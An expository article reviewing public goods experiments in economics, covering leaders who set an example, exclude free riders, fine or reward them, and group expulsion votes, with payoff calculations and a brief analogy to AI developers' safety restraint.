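# Leaders who can exclude or punish free riders: evidence from public goods experiments and its bearing on AI developers

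## The public goods game and what a leader's example achieves

A public goods game is an experiment about paying for something that a whole group will share. Each member receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, regardless of who contributed. The group earns most when everyone contributes, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. Economists have used the game since the 1980s to study cooperation. In many later versions, one member acts as a leader by contributing first, in view of the others. Some of these leaders can only set an example, while others can also fine members who contribute little or exclude them from the group for a time. Comparing the two kinds of leader can show what power over followers adds to a good example.

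AI developers face a similar problem, because restraint, such as delaying a release for more testing, is costly to the developer but partly benefits its rivals. A safety leader is a developer that takes such measures first and wants its rivals to follow. It can always set an example, but it may not have any power over its rivals.

### The payoffs

Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, used a standard version with four players. In every round each player receives an endowment e, contributes an amount c between zero and e, and earns

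e − c + αC

where C is the sum of all four contributions. The marginal return, α, is what each member gets back from one unit in the pot. It has to be below 1, so that contributing costs the contributor, and above one quarter, so that contributing benefits the group of four. Rivas and Sutter set e = 25 and α = 0.4. A player who puts in one unit gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6, but the four players together receive 1.6.

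Suppose that each player contributes either everything or nothing:

| Players who contribute all 25 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 |
| 4 | 40 | – |

If all four contribute, each earns 40, and if nobody does, each earns 25. A lone free rider, who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, earns 55. A contributor who switches to free riding gains 15 whatever the others do. Players who care only about their own money should therefore contribute nothing, and four such players end up with 25 each instead of 40. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't help them, because nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

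### Conditional cooperation and the usual decline

Real groups do better than this at first, but their contributions then fall. The leaderless groups that Rivas and Sutter report contributed an average of about 10 of their 25 units over the first 16 rounds and about 5 over the next eight.

Much of this depends on conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do, though often slightly less. Experimenters identify them by asking participants how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. In the 2001 experiment that introduced this method, about half the participants gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless. Thöni and Volk, in *Conditional Cooperation*, later combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that the original results largely held up.

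Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods*, traced the decline in contributions to the many people who want to give slightly less than others do. If everyone in a group starts by giving 10 units and then gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, each person's contribution falls below 4 units by the tenth round, even though nobody set out to free ride.

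### How a first mover could change this

In the sequential version, the leader contributes first, and the followers see the amount before they all choose their own contributions at the same time. The payoffs stay the same. Selfish followers would still contribute nothing, and a selfish leader who foresaw this would contribute nothing either. If the leader's example has any effect, it is presumably by changing what conditional cooperators expect of one another.

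Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, measured those expectations directly. In Erfurt, 96 students played ten rounds in 24 groups of four, with 20 tokens per player per round and α = 0.4. Half the groups had a randomly chosen leader, though the instructions never used the word "leader". In every round, participants also guessed what the others would contribute and earned money for accurate guesses. Participants gave about 0.9 tokens more for each additional token they expected from the others, with or without a leader.

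When a leader put in one more token, followers expected about 0.37 tokens more from each other, but one more token from the other followers in the previous round raised expectations by 0.52. So a leader's influence was strongest in the first round, when followers had nothing else to go on. After that, the group's own record counted for more, and a leader who started low had trouble raising expectations later.

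Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, offer a small model of why conditional cooperators respond to a leader. Each member contributes everything or nothing, and people dislike unequal earnings. Let *a* be how much a person minds earning less than others and *b* how much the person minds earning more. Free riders have *b* = 0. Conditional cooperators have *b* greater than 1 − α, so that they would rather contribute than take advantage of a group in which everyone else contributes. Let *x* be the share of free riders that a member expects. When all N members decide at once, a conditional cooperator will contribute (given that the other conditional cooperators do) if

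x < (α − 1 + b) / (a + b).

If a leader has already contributed, followers know that at least one member isn't free riding. This raises the ceiling on *x* by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − 2), which is 1.5 in a group of four. With α = 0.4 and both *a* and *b* at 0.8, a conditional cooperator tolerates up to 12.5% free riders in a leaderless group and up to about 19% if a leader has contributed. The same person gives nothing if the leader contributed nothing.

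The leader's own calculation is different. Where the followers' choice depends on the leader's, contributing is worthwhile for the leader if

x < (αN − 1) / (a + α(N − 1)),

which comes to 30% with the same numbers. The term *b* has dropped out. A leader who feels no discomfort at being ahead of others should still contribute if enough of them will follow, and should keep doing so even when a few do not.

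Taken literally, the model predicts contributions that are too low. With four players and α = 0.4, no permitted values of *a* and *b* raise the followers' ceiling above 30%. If about a third of people are free riders, the model therefore predicts zero contributions from the start, unless people are too optimistic about each other. The model is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

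### The average effect of an example

The best evidence on the size of the effect is the meta-analysis in the same paper. Eisenkopf and Kölpin looked for experiments that chose the leader at random and kept the groups together throughout. They found 20 such studies and obtained data on every individual decision from 14 of them. Eleven of the 14 also ran groups without a leader, which gave 369 groups to compare.

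Members of leaderless groups contributed 38% of their endowment on average (eleven studies), and members of groups with a leader contributed 51% (14 studies). The eleven studies that had both kinds of group give a cleaner estimate of the difference. In those studies, members of groups with a leader contributed 13 percentage points more, or 11 after adjusting for features such as group size and marginal return. The standard error is about 3 points, so it seems safe to say that a leader's example raises contributions on average.

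Followers only partly copied their leaders. Leaders contributed 60% of their endowment and followers 48%. When a leader gave 10 points more, followers gave about 7 points more, though this may be partly because leaders also adjust to how their followers have behaved. In Moxnes and van der Heijden's Norwegian experiment, one of the 14, leaders contributed 85% and followers only 25%, but members of leaderless groups contributed 14%.

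A leader's example does not stop contributions from declining. They fell by roughly one point per round in groups without a leader and by about half as much in groups with one. This difference is no longer statistically significant when Eisenkopf and Kölpin drop a single large study. The gain in the level of contributions remains without that study, but it is somewhat smaller.

One of their regressions implies that the gain shrinks as groups get larger, from about 17 points in groups of three to 11 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of six. This result deserves little weight because only two of the studies used groups of six, and those groups already contributed around 70% or more without a leader, which left less room for improvement.

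### Studies that find no gain

Results vary widely around the average. The eleven studies contain twelve comparisons, because one study tested two group sizes. Contributions were higher with a leader in eight comparisons and lower in four, and the differences ranged from a gain of 31 points to a loss of 8.

In Gächter and Renner's experiment, one of the four, groups with a leader contributed 9.64 of 20 tokens on average and leaderless groups 10.24, a difference that chance could easily explain. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than the leader and 0.77 less than they expected from the other followers. Leaders responded by cutting their own contributions over the ten rounds, and cooperation declined much as it did in the leaderless groups. But with only twelve groups of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 9% of the endowment, so the experiment can't rule out a true gain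 of the size that Eisenkopf and Kölpin found. It does show that followers can respond to a leader's example without the group ending up better off.

Examples also seem to work less well when members have different stakes. In *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, Yu and Kocher (2020) gave two members of each group a marginal return of 0.4 and the other two a return of 0.8. Neither low-return nor high-return leaders raised contributions significantly over the leaderless baseline. Pooling the two produced a marginally significant gain, but Yu and Kocher caution against making much of it. They explain the weak effect by members' disagreement about what a fair contribution was, since equal contributions leave the high-return members richer and equal earnings require those members to contribute more. High-return followers gave more than low-return followers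 when a high-return member led, but no more than them when a low-return member led.

All the leaders in the meta-analysis were chosen by chance, but Rivas and Sutter compared volunteer leaders with imposed ones. In 17 groups, any member could volunteer to lead in a given round, and contributions averaged 15.7 of 25 units. In 14 other groups, the experimenters imposed the same sequence of leaders that had emerged among the volunteers, and contributions averaged only 8.7, slightly below the 10.0 of leaderless groups. Part of this gap may arise because volunteers are probably more generous than people selected by chance. Rivas and Sutter also had the leader contribute last in 18 groups, where contributions averaged 10.9, not a significant improvement on having no leader. Moving in sequence is therefore not enough to raise contributions unless followers see the leader's example before they decide.

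Yu and Kocher also let members volunteer to lead, and found that this option raised contributions only slightly. Followers took heavy advantage of volunteers with the low return, and those members became less willing to lead as the rounds went on. Groups without a volunteer contributed very little.

### Who gets the benefit

All members receive the same share of the pot, so anyone who contributes more than the others earns less than they do. Gächter and Renner call this the "leader's curse", and Eisenkopf and Kölpin confirm it in the pooled data.

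To illustrate the amounts, we can apply the meta-analysis averages to the four-player game with 25 units and α = 0.4, though the underlying experiments used various group sizes and returns. A leader who contributes 60% earns 30.4 units per round, and followers who contribute 48% earn 33.4. In a leaderless group where everyone contributes 38%, each member earns 30.7. In this example, the leader earns about as much as she would have without leading, while each follower earns 2.7 units more.

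A leader who can only set an example can do little about free riders. She can contribute less in the next round, but that hurts the followers who matched her contribution as much as those who did not. Exclusion power lets her target a free rider by barring that member from the group and its shared returns for a time. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) found that leaders raised contributions most when they had this power.

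## Theory: how the threat of exclusion differs from the threat of a fine

A leader who can exclude free riders threatens them with the loss of a shared benefit, while a leader who can fine them takes their money directly. A free rider loses little from exclusion if the group produces little, so the threat of exclusion is better at protecting cooperation than at starting it. A fine can do both, but the leader has to pay to impose it.

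### What a round outside the group costs

In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, as Rivas and Sutter describe it, the leader sees all the contributions and may then bar one follower from the next round. The barred follower still receives the endowment but gets nothing from the pot, and can return after that round.

Suppose that all n members have been contributing their whole endowment e, so that each earns αne. A member who contributes nothing keeps e and loses only αe from the pot, which is a gain of (1 − α)e. If the leader then bars this member for a round, the member earns e instead of αne, which is a loss of (αn − 1)e. The threat removes the profit from free riding if

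(αn − 1)e ≥ (1 − α)e, which simplifies to α ≥ 2/(n + 1).

For a group of four the threshold is 0.4, which is also the marginal return in this experiment. With e = 25, the gain from free riding and the loss from exclusion are both 15. A free rider whom the leader always catches earns 55 in one round and 25 in the next, averaging 40, the same as a steady contributor. If the leader sometimes misses a free rider, free riding earns more than contributing.

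Other experimenters have used much harsher forms of exclusion. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, let groups of six vote a member out for the rest of the game. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let groups of 16 vote a member into a second group for the remaining rounds, with half the endowment. In both cases the members voted and there was no leader. The same arithmetic, assuming that everyone else contributes everything and that the outcast has no useful partners, gives:

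| Experiment | n | α | e | Gain from free riding once | Loss per round outside | Length of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Güth and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 25 | 15 | 15 | One round |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 6 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 26 | Rest of the game |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 16 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 27 | Rest of the game |

The penalty of exclusion does not depend on the size of the shortfall. In the four-player game, a follower who gives 20 units instead of 25 gains only 3, but would lose 15 if the leader excluded them. Exclusion should therefore deter small shortfalls very well if followers believe the leader would use it against them, but the leader often has a reason not to.

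### What the leader and the others give up

Excluding someone who would have contributed nothing leaves the other three members' earnings unchanged at 30 each. If the excluded person would have contributed c, each remaining member loses αc. For a follower who would have given 20 units, that is a loss of 8 units a round for every other member, including the leader.

Groups in experiments do lose money by expelling contributors. Cinyabuguma and colleagues calculate that most expelled members had just contributed something. These contributors had given a little over 6 of their 10 experimental dollars on average. Had they kept contributing as much, each would have earned every remaining member about 1.20 experimental dollars a round.

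Exclusion also shrinks the group, and a small group may not be worth contributing to. With α = 0.4, three full contributors earn 30 each, but two would earn only 20 each, less than the 25 they could have kept. A leader who barred two of her three followers would have no financial reason to keep contributing with the third. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues avoided this problem by setting α at 0.6, so even two remaining members could gain by contributing.

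### When several members free ride together

A barred member loses a share of the pot, so the threat of exclusion has little force when the pot is small. Suppose the leader contributes 25 and the three followers contribute nothing. Each follower earns 35 and the leader earns 10. She can bar only one follower for the next round, and if the others carry on as before, that follower earns 25. A follower who started contributing to avoid this would earn only 20. Being barred is better than contributing, so no follower has a reason to contribute first, even though each would earn 40 if everyone contributed.

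Even two followers can weaken the threat by free riding in the same round, because the leader can exclude only one of them. She therefore depends on her example, or on the followers' goodwill, to raise contributions enough that a follower would lose by being excluded.

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) studied a rule that can exclude several people at once. In groups of four, with α = 0.5, everyone who made the lowest contribution got nothing from the pot in that same round, unless all four had contributed the same amount. This is much harsher than barring someone from the next round, because the free rider never collects the initial gain. But it does not rule out joint defection. If everyone contributes the same amount, from zero to the full endowment, a member who gives less is excluded and one who gives more loses money. Every equal level of contributions is therefore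 an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own contribution.

In practice, the groups moved towards the best of these equilibria. They contributed 88% of their endowment on average, compared with 31% in groups without the rule, though there were only six groups of each kind. Croson and colleagues also tried dividing the excluded members' shares among those who remained. Contributing slightly more than everyone else then becomes so profitable that full contribution is the only equilibrium. Contributions under this rule averaged 97%.

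The rule had a much smaller effect in a version where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group produced. Contributions averaged 44% with exclusion and 22% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the lowest contributor punishes that person, but their low contribution still determines what everyone else receives.

### What it costs to fine a free rider

In *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments*, Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018) let leaders fine followers in groups of four, with e = 20 and α = 0.4. This is central punishment, in which only one member or official can fine. In every round the leader receives 20 extra points, which she can keep or spend on fines. Each point she spends takes 3 points from the follower she chooses.

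A follower who contributes nothing gains 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The leader can cancel that gain by spending 4 points, and if she spends a fifth, the follower loses by free riding. She can also match the fine to the offence. For example, a follower who gives 15 points instead of 20 gains 3, which she can cancel by spending 1.

Unlike exclusion, a fine lowers a free rider's earnings by just as much when nobody else contributes. If the leader contributes 20 and all three followers contribute nothing, each follower earns 28 before fines, and a follower who contributed alone would earn 16. The leader can reduce each free rider's earnings to 13 by spending 5 points on each, which uses 15 of her 20 points. Followers who expect these fines do better by contributing, whatever the others do. The fine also takes effect in the same round, so it can deter free riding even in the last round, when the leader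 can't exclude anyone from a later one.

The leader has to pay to fine even a complete free rider, whom she could exclude at no cost. The fine may still be worth it, because a free rider who switches to full contributions earns her 8 points a round. But she cannot recover the cost of a fine in the last round.

The effect of a fine depends heavily on how much the target loses for each point the leader spends. If each point spent took only 1 point from the target, the leader would have to spend 12 to cancel the same gain. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied this effectiveness in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Goods Experiments* and found that contributions rose steadily with it. Below a certain level of effectiveness, fines did not stop the usual decline in contributions.

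Fines also destroy points. When the leader spends 5 points to take 15, the group is 20 points poorer. Most of the evidence on this comes from peer punishment, in which every member can fine every other. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the threat of peer punishment raises cooperation but has a less clear effect on total earnings. Groups often earn less than they would without fines, at least until cooperation has risen enough to make most fines unnecessary.

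### Benefits that can be withheld

A leader needs access to a person's earnings to fine them, but can exclude them only from a club good, which is a shared benefit that outsiders can be kept from using. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that expulsion cannot remedy free riding on national defence or clean air, because everyone in the area benefits from them. Expulsion does suit partnerships, teams and associations, which share their benefits only among members.

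Many benefits can be only partly withheld, and the threat of exclusion can fail even when a fairly small share still reaches outsiders. Suppose that a barred member of the four-player game still receives half of what the pot would have paid. The other three contribute 75 units in total, which would pay the outsider 30, so the outsider gets 15 and keeps the endowment of 25. The total is 40, the same as a contributor earns when all four cooperate, so the outsider loses nothing by being excluded and earns 10 units more than each of the three who still contribute.

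### Why purely selfish players ignore both threats

Suppose everyone cares only about their own money, and everyone knows this. No exclusion can follow the last round, so nobody contributes in it. A member whom the leader excludes from that round therefore loses nothing, so the threat of exclusion cannot deter free riding in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody contributes at any point, just as they wouldn't without a leader.

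Fines fail for a slightly different reason. A selfish leader will not pay to fine anyone in the last round, because she gains nothing from it. The followers know this and contribute nothing in that round. A fine in the round before would not change that, so she will not pay for one then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gürerk and colleagues therefore predict no fines and no contributions among selfish players.

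The prediction is less firm for exclusion. Fining a follower leaves a selfish leader worse off, but Rivas and Sutter observe that she is indifferent about excluding a follower she expects to contribute nothing anyway.

### Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model of ostracism

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, used this indifference to show that, under certain assumptions, selfish players can cooperate until the last round. Their groups have no leader. Before each round of contributions, any member can expel any other for one round, at no direct cost. In a strategy called Banishment, members contribute until the last round and expel anyone who has just broken the rules. That includes free riders, members who expelled someone without cause, and members who failed to expel someone they should have.

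In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, nobody contributes in the last round, so the group loses nothing by expelling someone who free rode in the round before. They assume that people would rather be in the group than out of it even when nobody contributes, and that being expelled is a greater loss than the cost of contributing. The threat of expulsion from the last round is therefore enough to make everyone contribute in the next-to-last round.

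In earlier rounds, the group does lose something by expelling a member. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give the example of Uurguu, a tribesman who skips a hunt. He argues that he has as much reason as anyone to join the next one, and that everybody will have less meat if the tribe drives him out. The tribe expels him anyway, because under Banishment a member who refused to take part would be expelled next. That member would bear this penalty alone, while the whole group shares the loss of a hunter.

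This result does not carry over to the experiment by Güth and colleagues. In that experiment, a barred follower keeps 25 units, which is what members earn when nobody contributes, so exclusion from the last round is no punishment. If barred followers also had to give up 20 of those 25 units, they would lose more than the 15 they could gain by free riding in the round before, and the threat could work among selfish players. But nobody can bar the leader, so she faces no penalty for sparing a free rider. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen consider their model less suitable for hierarchies.

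Cooperation in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model is also fragile, because members are indifferent about expelling someone in the last round. Cinyabuguma and colleagues charged members about one US cent for each successful vote to expel. In a longer working paper of the same title, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) explain why even this small charge would deter selfish players from expelling anyone. Nobody would pay it after round 14 of 15, when there is nothing left to gain, and without that threat cooperation unravels round by round back to the start. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that if members instead get a small satisfaction from expelling wrongdoers, cooperation until the last round is the only equilibrium.

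Ostracism can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. In one example, six people earn 25 each in a round if they all follow a harmful custom and 100 each if they all abandon it. Someone who breaks the custom alone earns 40, but then loses 150 in the next round if the others expel them. The group can therefore keep following the custom, even though every member would earn more if they all abandoned it.

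### Why social preferences change the prediction

Most people are not purely selfish. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, show that if some people care about equity, stable cooperation is possible even though punishing free riders is costly. Others may act out of reciprocity, answering friendly or hostile behaviour in kind. *Why social preferences matter* stresses that reciprocity does not depend on expected future gain, so a reciprocal leader might punish even in the last round.

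Even very weak feelings about unequal earnings should be enough to make a leader use exclusion. Suppose she and two followers contribute everything while the third follower contributes nothing. She earns 30 and the free rider earns 55. If she bars a follower who would have free ridden again, she still earns 30 and the free rider earns 25. Being well behind a free rider only has to bother her slightly more than being a little ahead of one. A fine costs her money, so she must either have stronger feelings or expect to recover the cost.

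Conditional cooperators also restore the threat near the end of the game. Suppose a selfish follower expects the other three to give 12.5 units each in the last round. The follower would earn 40 units in that round by staying in the group and free riding, compared with 25 outside it. The difference of 15 units equals the gain from free riding in the next-to-last round. If the follower expects the others to give more than 12.5 units each, the best plan is to contribute until the last round and then stop. Cinyabuguma and colleagues saw contributions collapse in the last round, which suggests that many of their participants had been contributing mainly to avoid expulsion.

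The 2004 working paper points out that if people merely think others enjoy punishing, even a selfish member might vote to expel a free rider, because the expulsion would frighten the rest into contributing more.

### Five conditions for a sanction to work

A lever is anything a leader could withhold from another member or impose on them. It can change that member's behaviour only if five conditions hold.

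1. Contributions are visible. A laboratory leader sees them on a screen, but elsewhere she may depend on reports. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that permanent exclusion can discourage honest reporting, because a victim may prefer to cheat as well before the news gets out. Exclusion that allows for forgiveness can do better. In an experiment by Kamei and Putterman (2015), most cooperators paid to report a partner who had defected, although they had nothing to gain from it themselves.

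2. The leader can withhold the benefit. This condition applies to exclusion. For a fine, the equivalent is being able to take the target's money, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note that many groups have no legal authority to do so.

3. The loss outweighs the gain from defecting. The target will also consider the chance of getting away with it. If the leader acts against only half of all free riders, the penalty has to be twice as large.

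4. The leader will bear the cost of using the sanction. Among competitors the danger may be that she is too willing. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen say that their model does not fit an industry with a few large sellers, partly because sellers usually cannot expel a rival and partly because they would profit from the rival's disappearance. The problem there would be to prevent exclusions that nobody had provoked.

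5. The target cannot escape or retaliate. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues argue that exclusion loses some of its force if the outcast can join another group. Retaliation can deter people from punishing, or lead to antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) conclude that most antisocial punishment in typical experiments is pre-emptive retaliation, aimed at cooperators who seem likely to impose fines themselves.

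## Laboratory experiments with leaders who can exclude

The main evidence that exclusion power makes a leader more effective comes from the experiment that Güth and colleagues ran in Jena, Germany. Fourteen groups whose leader could bar one follower at a time contributed 83% of their endowment on average, compared with 40% in 14 groups without a leader. Rivas and Sutter later reanalysed both sets of groups and added several new versions of the game in the same laboratory. Their exclusion figures come from the same 56 students, so they aren't a replication.

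### How the experiment worked

The students sat at computers and stayed in the same groups of four. One member, drawn at random, was the leader for the first 16 rounds. The instructions called this person the "early contributor" and did not mention leadership. After each round, everyone saw what each numbered member had contributed. A follower could therefore build a reputation within the group, although nobody knew who the other members were.

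The leader could bar only one follower at a time, and never the same one two rounds in a row. The sums of money were small. A unit was worth 6 euro cents, and only one round in four counted for payment. If everyone was contributing everything, being barred for a round cost a follower 15 units, or about 22 cents on average.

### Contributions and earnings

Contributions declined as usual in the leaderless groups, but in the groups whose leader could exclude, they started high and stayed high for all 16 rounds. Rivas and Sutter estimate the difference at 10.9 units of the 25-unit endowment, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 60% of the endowment. Even the low end is about twice the average gain of 13 points that Eisenkopf and Kölpin found for leaders who can only set an example.

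Güth and colleagues also ran groups whose leader had no power over the others, and these leaders raised contributions by less.

Contributions in these groups started high, which is a little surprising, because one might expect a leader to need several rounds to build them up before the threat of exclusion had any effect. Perhaps the followers expected one another to take the threat seriously, or perhaps a generous first contribution from the leader was enough.

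Leaders with exclusion power also had less reason to feel exploited. They gave only about 0.6 units more than followers after similar rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of these groups earned roughly 36 units a round, counting the rounds that excluded followers sat out, compared with 31 in the leaderless groups and a maximum of 40. Unlike leaders who can only set an example, these leaders clearly gained from leading.

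Güth and colleagues rotated the role of leader among members in some groups. This made no significant difference to contributions, although with so few groups a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. If rotation does make no difference, the effect of a leader does not depend on one person building up authority over many rounds.

### Whom the leaders barred

Rivas and Sutter do not report how many times leaders used their power to exclude, but the number can be calculated from their sample sizes. Three followers in each of 14 groups over 16 rounds should give 672 observations, but the regression on exclusion has 645. Two other regressions that include these groups are also short by 27 observations each. A barred follower makes no decision, so the 27 missing observations must be the rounds that barred followers sat out.

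Leaders therefore excluded someone 27 times, or about twice per group. They had 210 opportunities to do so and used about one in eight. These counts would not include any exclusions after round 16.

Leaders mostly barred followers who had given less than the rest of the group. A follower's chance of being barred rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each unit they gave below the leader's own contribution, so a shortfall of 10 units would add about 4 points to the average risk of 4%. Rivas and Sutter also saw a few cases of antisocial punishment. Leaders were about as likely to bar someone late in the 16 rounds as early on.

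### How barred followers behaved on their return

Rivas and Sutter estimate that followers who had just been excluded from a round contributed 2 units more than their group's recent record would predict. They conclude that exclusion makes people contribute more afterwards. The evidence for this is weak, partly because the estimate barely differs from zero statistically.

The regression's prediction for each member depends on the group's total contribution in the previous round, which includes only three contributions instead of four when a follower is barred. Each missing unit lowers the prediction by 0.21 units, so the absence of someone who would have given 20 lowers it by about 4. A returning follower who gave what members of these groups usually give would therefore exceed the prediction by about 4 units. An estimate of 2 is compatible with returning followers giving somewhat less than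 the others. It also doesn't provide the comparison one would want, between what these followers gave before and after they were barred.

### What a rarely used threat shows

Excluding free riders raises the average contribution among the remaining members even if nobody changes their behaviour, but this explains little of the high average in these groups. Barred followers missed only 3% of all decisions. Had they contributed nothing in those decisions, the average would have been about 81% instead of 83%. Almost all of the gain must therefore come from people who were in the group and chose to contribute more.

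The leaders may not have excluded followers often enough for deterrence alone to explain how much the followers gave. Suppose that everyone else gives 20 or 21 units, the average in these groups. A follower who gives 10 units less than the others gains 6 units at once and loses about 12 if the leader responds by excluding them. Giving less is therefore unprofitable only if the leader responds at least half the time. The estimates above suggest a risk closer to 10% for a shortfall of this size, though the risk may rise faster for followers who give almost nothing.

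So the followers probably had other reasons to contribute. They may have overestimated the risk of exclusion, especially in the early rounds, before they had seen how the leader would act. They may have disliked being excluded for reasons other than the money they would lose. The leader's power may also have reassured conditional cooperators that the threat of exclusion would make others contribute. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not measure followers' expectations.

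### Votes on keeping the leader

Before rounds 17 and 21, each group with exclusion power voted on whether to keep its leader for the next four rounds. All four members had to agree, including the leader herself. If anyone voted no, the group played without a leader, and nobody could exclude anyone. Rivas and Sutter used the same rule in most of their own versions of the game:

| Kind of leader | Contributions, rounds 1–16 | Contributions, rounds 17–24 | Kept leader, first vote | Kept leader, second vote |
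|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 40% | 20% | – | – |
| Contributes first and can exclude | 83% | 67% | 8 of 14 groups | 9 of 14 groups |
| Contributes first and can reward | 57% | 35% | 5 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| Volunteers to contribute first, no other power | 63% | 44% | 7 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Contributes last, no other power | 44% | 31% | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Güth and colleagues write that only a minority of groups succeeded in installing a leader, which seems to conflict with their finding that 57% and then 64% of the groups with exclusion power approved their leader. They probably wrote this because they were counting all the kinds of leader they tested, including those with no power, and because only six of the 14 groups with exclusion power kept their leader both times. Another five kept her once and three never did.

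The unanimity requirement also makes leaders look less popular than they were. If members voted independently, approval by 57% of groups would mean that about 87% of individuals voted yes. With the same votes, a rule requiring at least three yes votes out of four would have kept the leader in about 90% of groups.

The groups that rejected a leader twice were the ones that had contributed least in the first 16 rounds. In the groups whose leader could exclude or reward, members were more likely to vote for the leader the more the other members had contributed. Their own past contributions did not significantly predict their votes, which gives little support to the idea that free riders were voting to escape the threat of exclusion. People seem to have decided whether to keep a leader based on the results she had brought.

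Groups that kept their leader already differed before the vote from groups that did not, so it is hard to learn much by comparing them. It is fairer to compare all 14 groups that started with exclusion power, however they voted, with groups that had never had a leader. The 14 groups contributed 67% over the last eight rounds, while the groups that had never had a leader were down to 20%. Offering a group this kind of leader therefore raised contributions considerably, even though a single member could reject her.

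### A leader who can reward instead

In 19 of the groups that Rivas and Sutter added, the leader could reward followers. After each round she could give 10 units to one of them, which cost her and each of the two other followers 2 units. These groups contributed 57% of their endowment, which is more than the leaderless groups contributed, though the difference is only marginally significant. It is not significantly more than the groups that Güth and colleagues observed with a powerless leader. Contributions declined over time, as they did in the leaderless groups.

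Rivas and Sutter conclude that exclusion is more effective than reward. This is true of the two powers they tested, but the reward was also weaker. A follower gave up 15 units by contributing everything instead of nothing, but was only 12 units better off receiving the reward than if it went to someone else. Even a follower who was certain of being rewarded for contributing would therefore have earned more by free riding. The leader could also reward only one of the three followers in a round, whereas all three risked being the one she excluded.

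Leaders gave fewer rewards as the rounds went on, which Rivas and Sutter suggest may partly explain the lower contributions. Followers who had just received a reward gave 4.4 units more than predicted in the next round. Some of this difference must be because leaders tended to reward people who were already generous.

### Members with unequal endowments

Everyone in the Jena groups had the same endowment and the same return from the pot. Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), in *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, studied groups whose members had different endowments. A leader still raised contributions, but by less than in groups with equal endowments, and giving the leader the power to exclude does not appear to have raised them significantly further. Three of the four economists who ran the Jena experiment also ran this one, so the contrast is unlikely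 to come from a different understanding of what a leader is.

One possible explanation is that people disagree about what a fair contribution is, which is how Yu and Kocher explained their weak results with unequal returns. A leader who can exclude has to decide who deserves to be excluded, and this is harder if a poor follower has given everything and a rich one has given a larger amount but only half of what they had.

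The incentives are also different. Suppose that two members of a group have 35 units each and the other two have 15, with a marginal return of 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each member earns 40 units:

| Endowment | Gain from free riding once | Loss from being barred for a round |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 21 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 | 25 |

The threat of exclusion is more than strong enough to deter the poorer members, but it hardly matters to the richer ones, who control 70% of the group's resources and do almost as well on their own. These endowments are invented, and the result may have another cause. A statistically insignificant difference also doesn't prove that exclusion power had no effect. Still, the result suggests that the large effect in Jena may depend on members having the same amount to lose.

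### Expulsion by group vote

Exclusion can also work without a leader. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, groups whose members could vote to expel one another came close to contributing everything, and they earned significantly more than groups that could not expel anyone. According to an earlier working paper, the groups expelled only the lowest contributors.

Maier-Rigaud and colleagues recruited 96 students in Bonn and divided them into 16 groups of six. Each group played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without, and half the groups played the expulsion rounds first. A group of five or six needed three votes to expel someone, and voting was free. Expelled members stayed out for the rest of the game.

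The students used this power quickly. In the first round with expulsion, 70% of them voted against someone, and the groups expelled nine people. They expelled seven more in the second round, nine over the next six rounds and four in each of the last two. Altogether, 33 of the 96 students were expelled.

After the first rounds, those who remained contributed more than 80% of their endowment, but the average was about 70% if expelled members, who contributed nothing, are included. The number of expulsions in each round, together with the size of the regression samples, implies that expelled members missed about 19% of all the decisions they could have made. In Jena, the figure was 3%. The comparison shows that a group can reach a high level of contributions with far fewer and shorter exclusions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that leaders use exclusion more sparingly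 than voters do.

Maier-Rigaud and colleagues report that expulsion raised earnings despite the smaller groups, unlike fines in most experiments. This result is less secure than the rise in contributions, because the difference in earnings is significant only at the 7% level when they treat each group as a single observation and count the expelled members.

The votes themselves seem to have worked as warnings. A member's share of the votes rose by about 12 percentage points for each token they gave below the others' average. Giving more than the average had no effect on that share, so there was little sign of antisocial punishment. Members who received votes but kept their place gave slightly more in the next round, about 0.2 of their 10 tokens for every ten percentage points of the vote.

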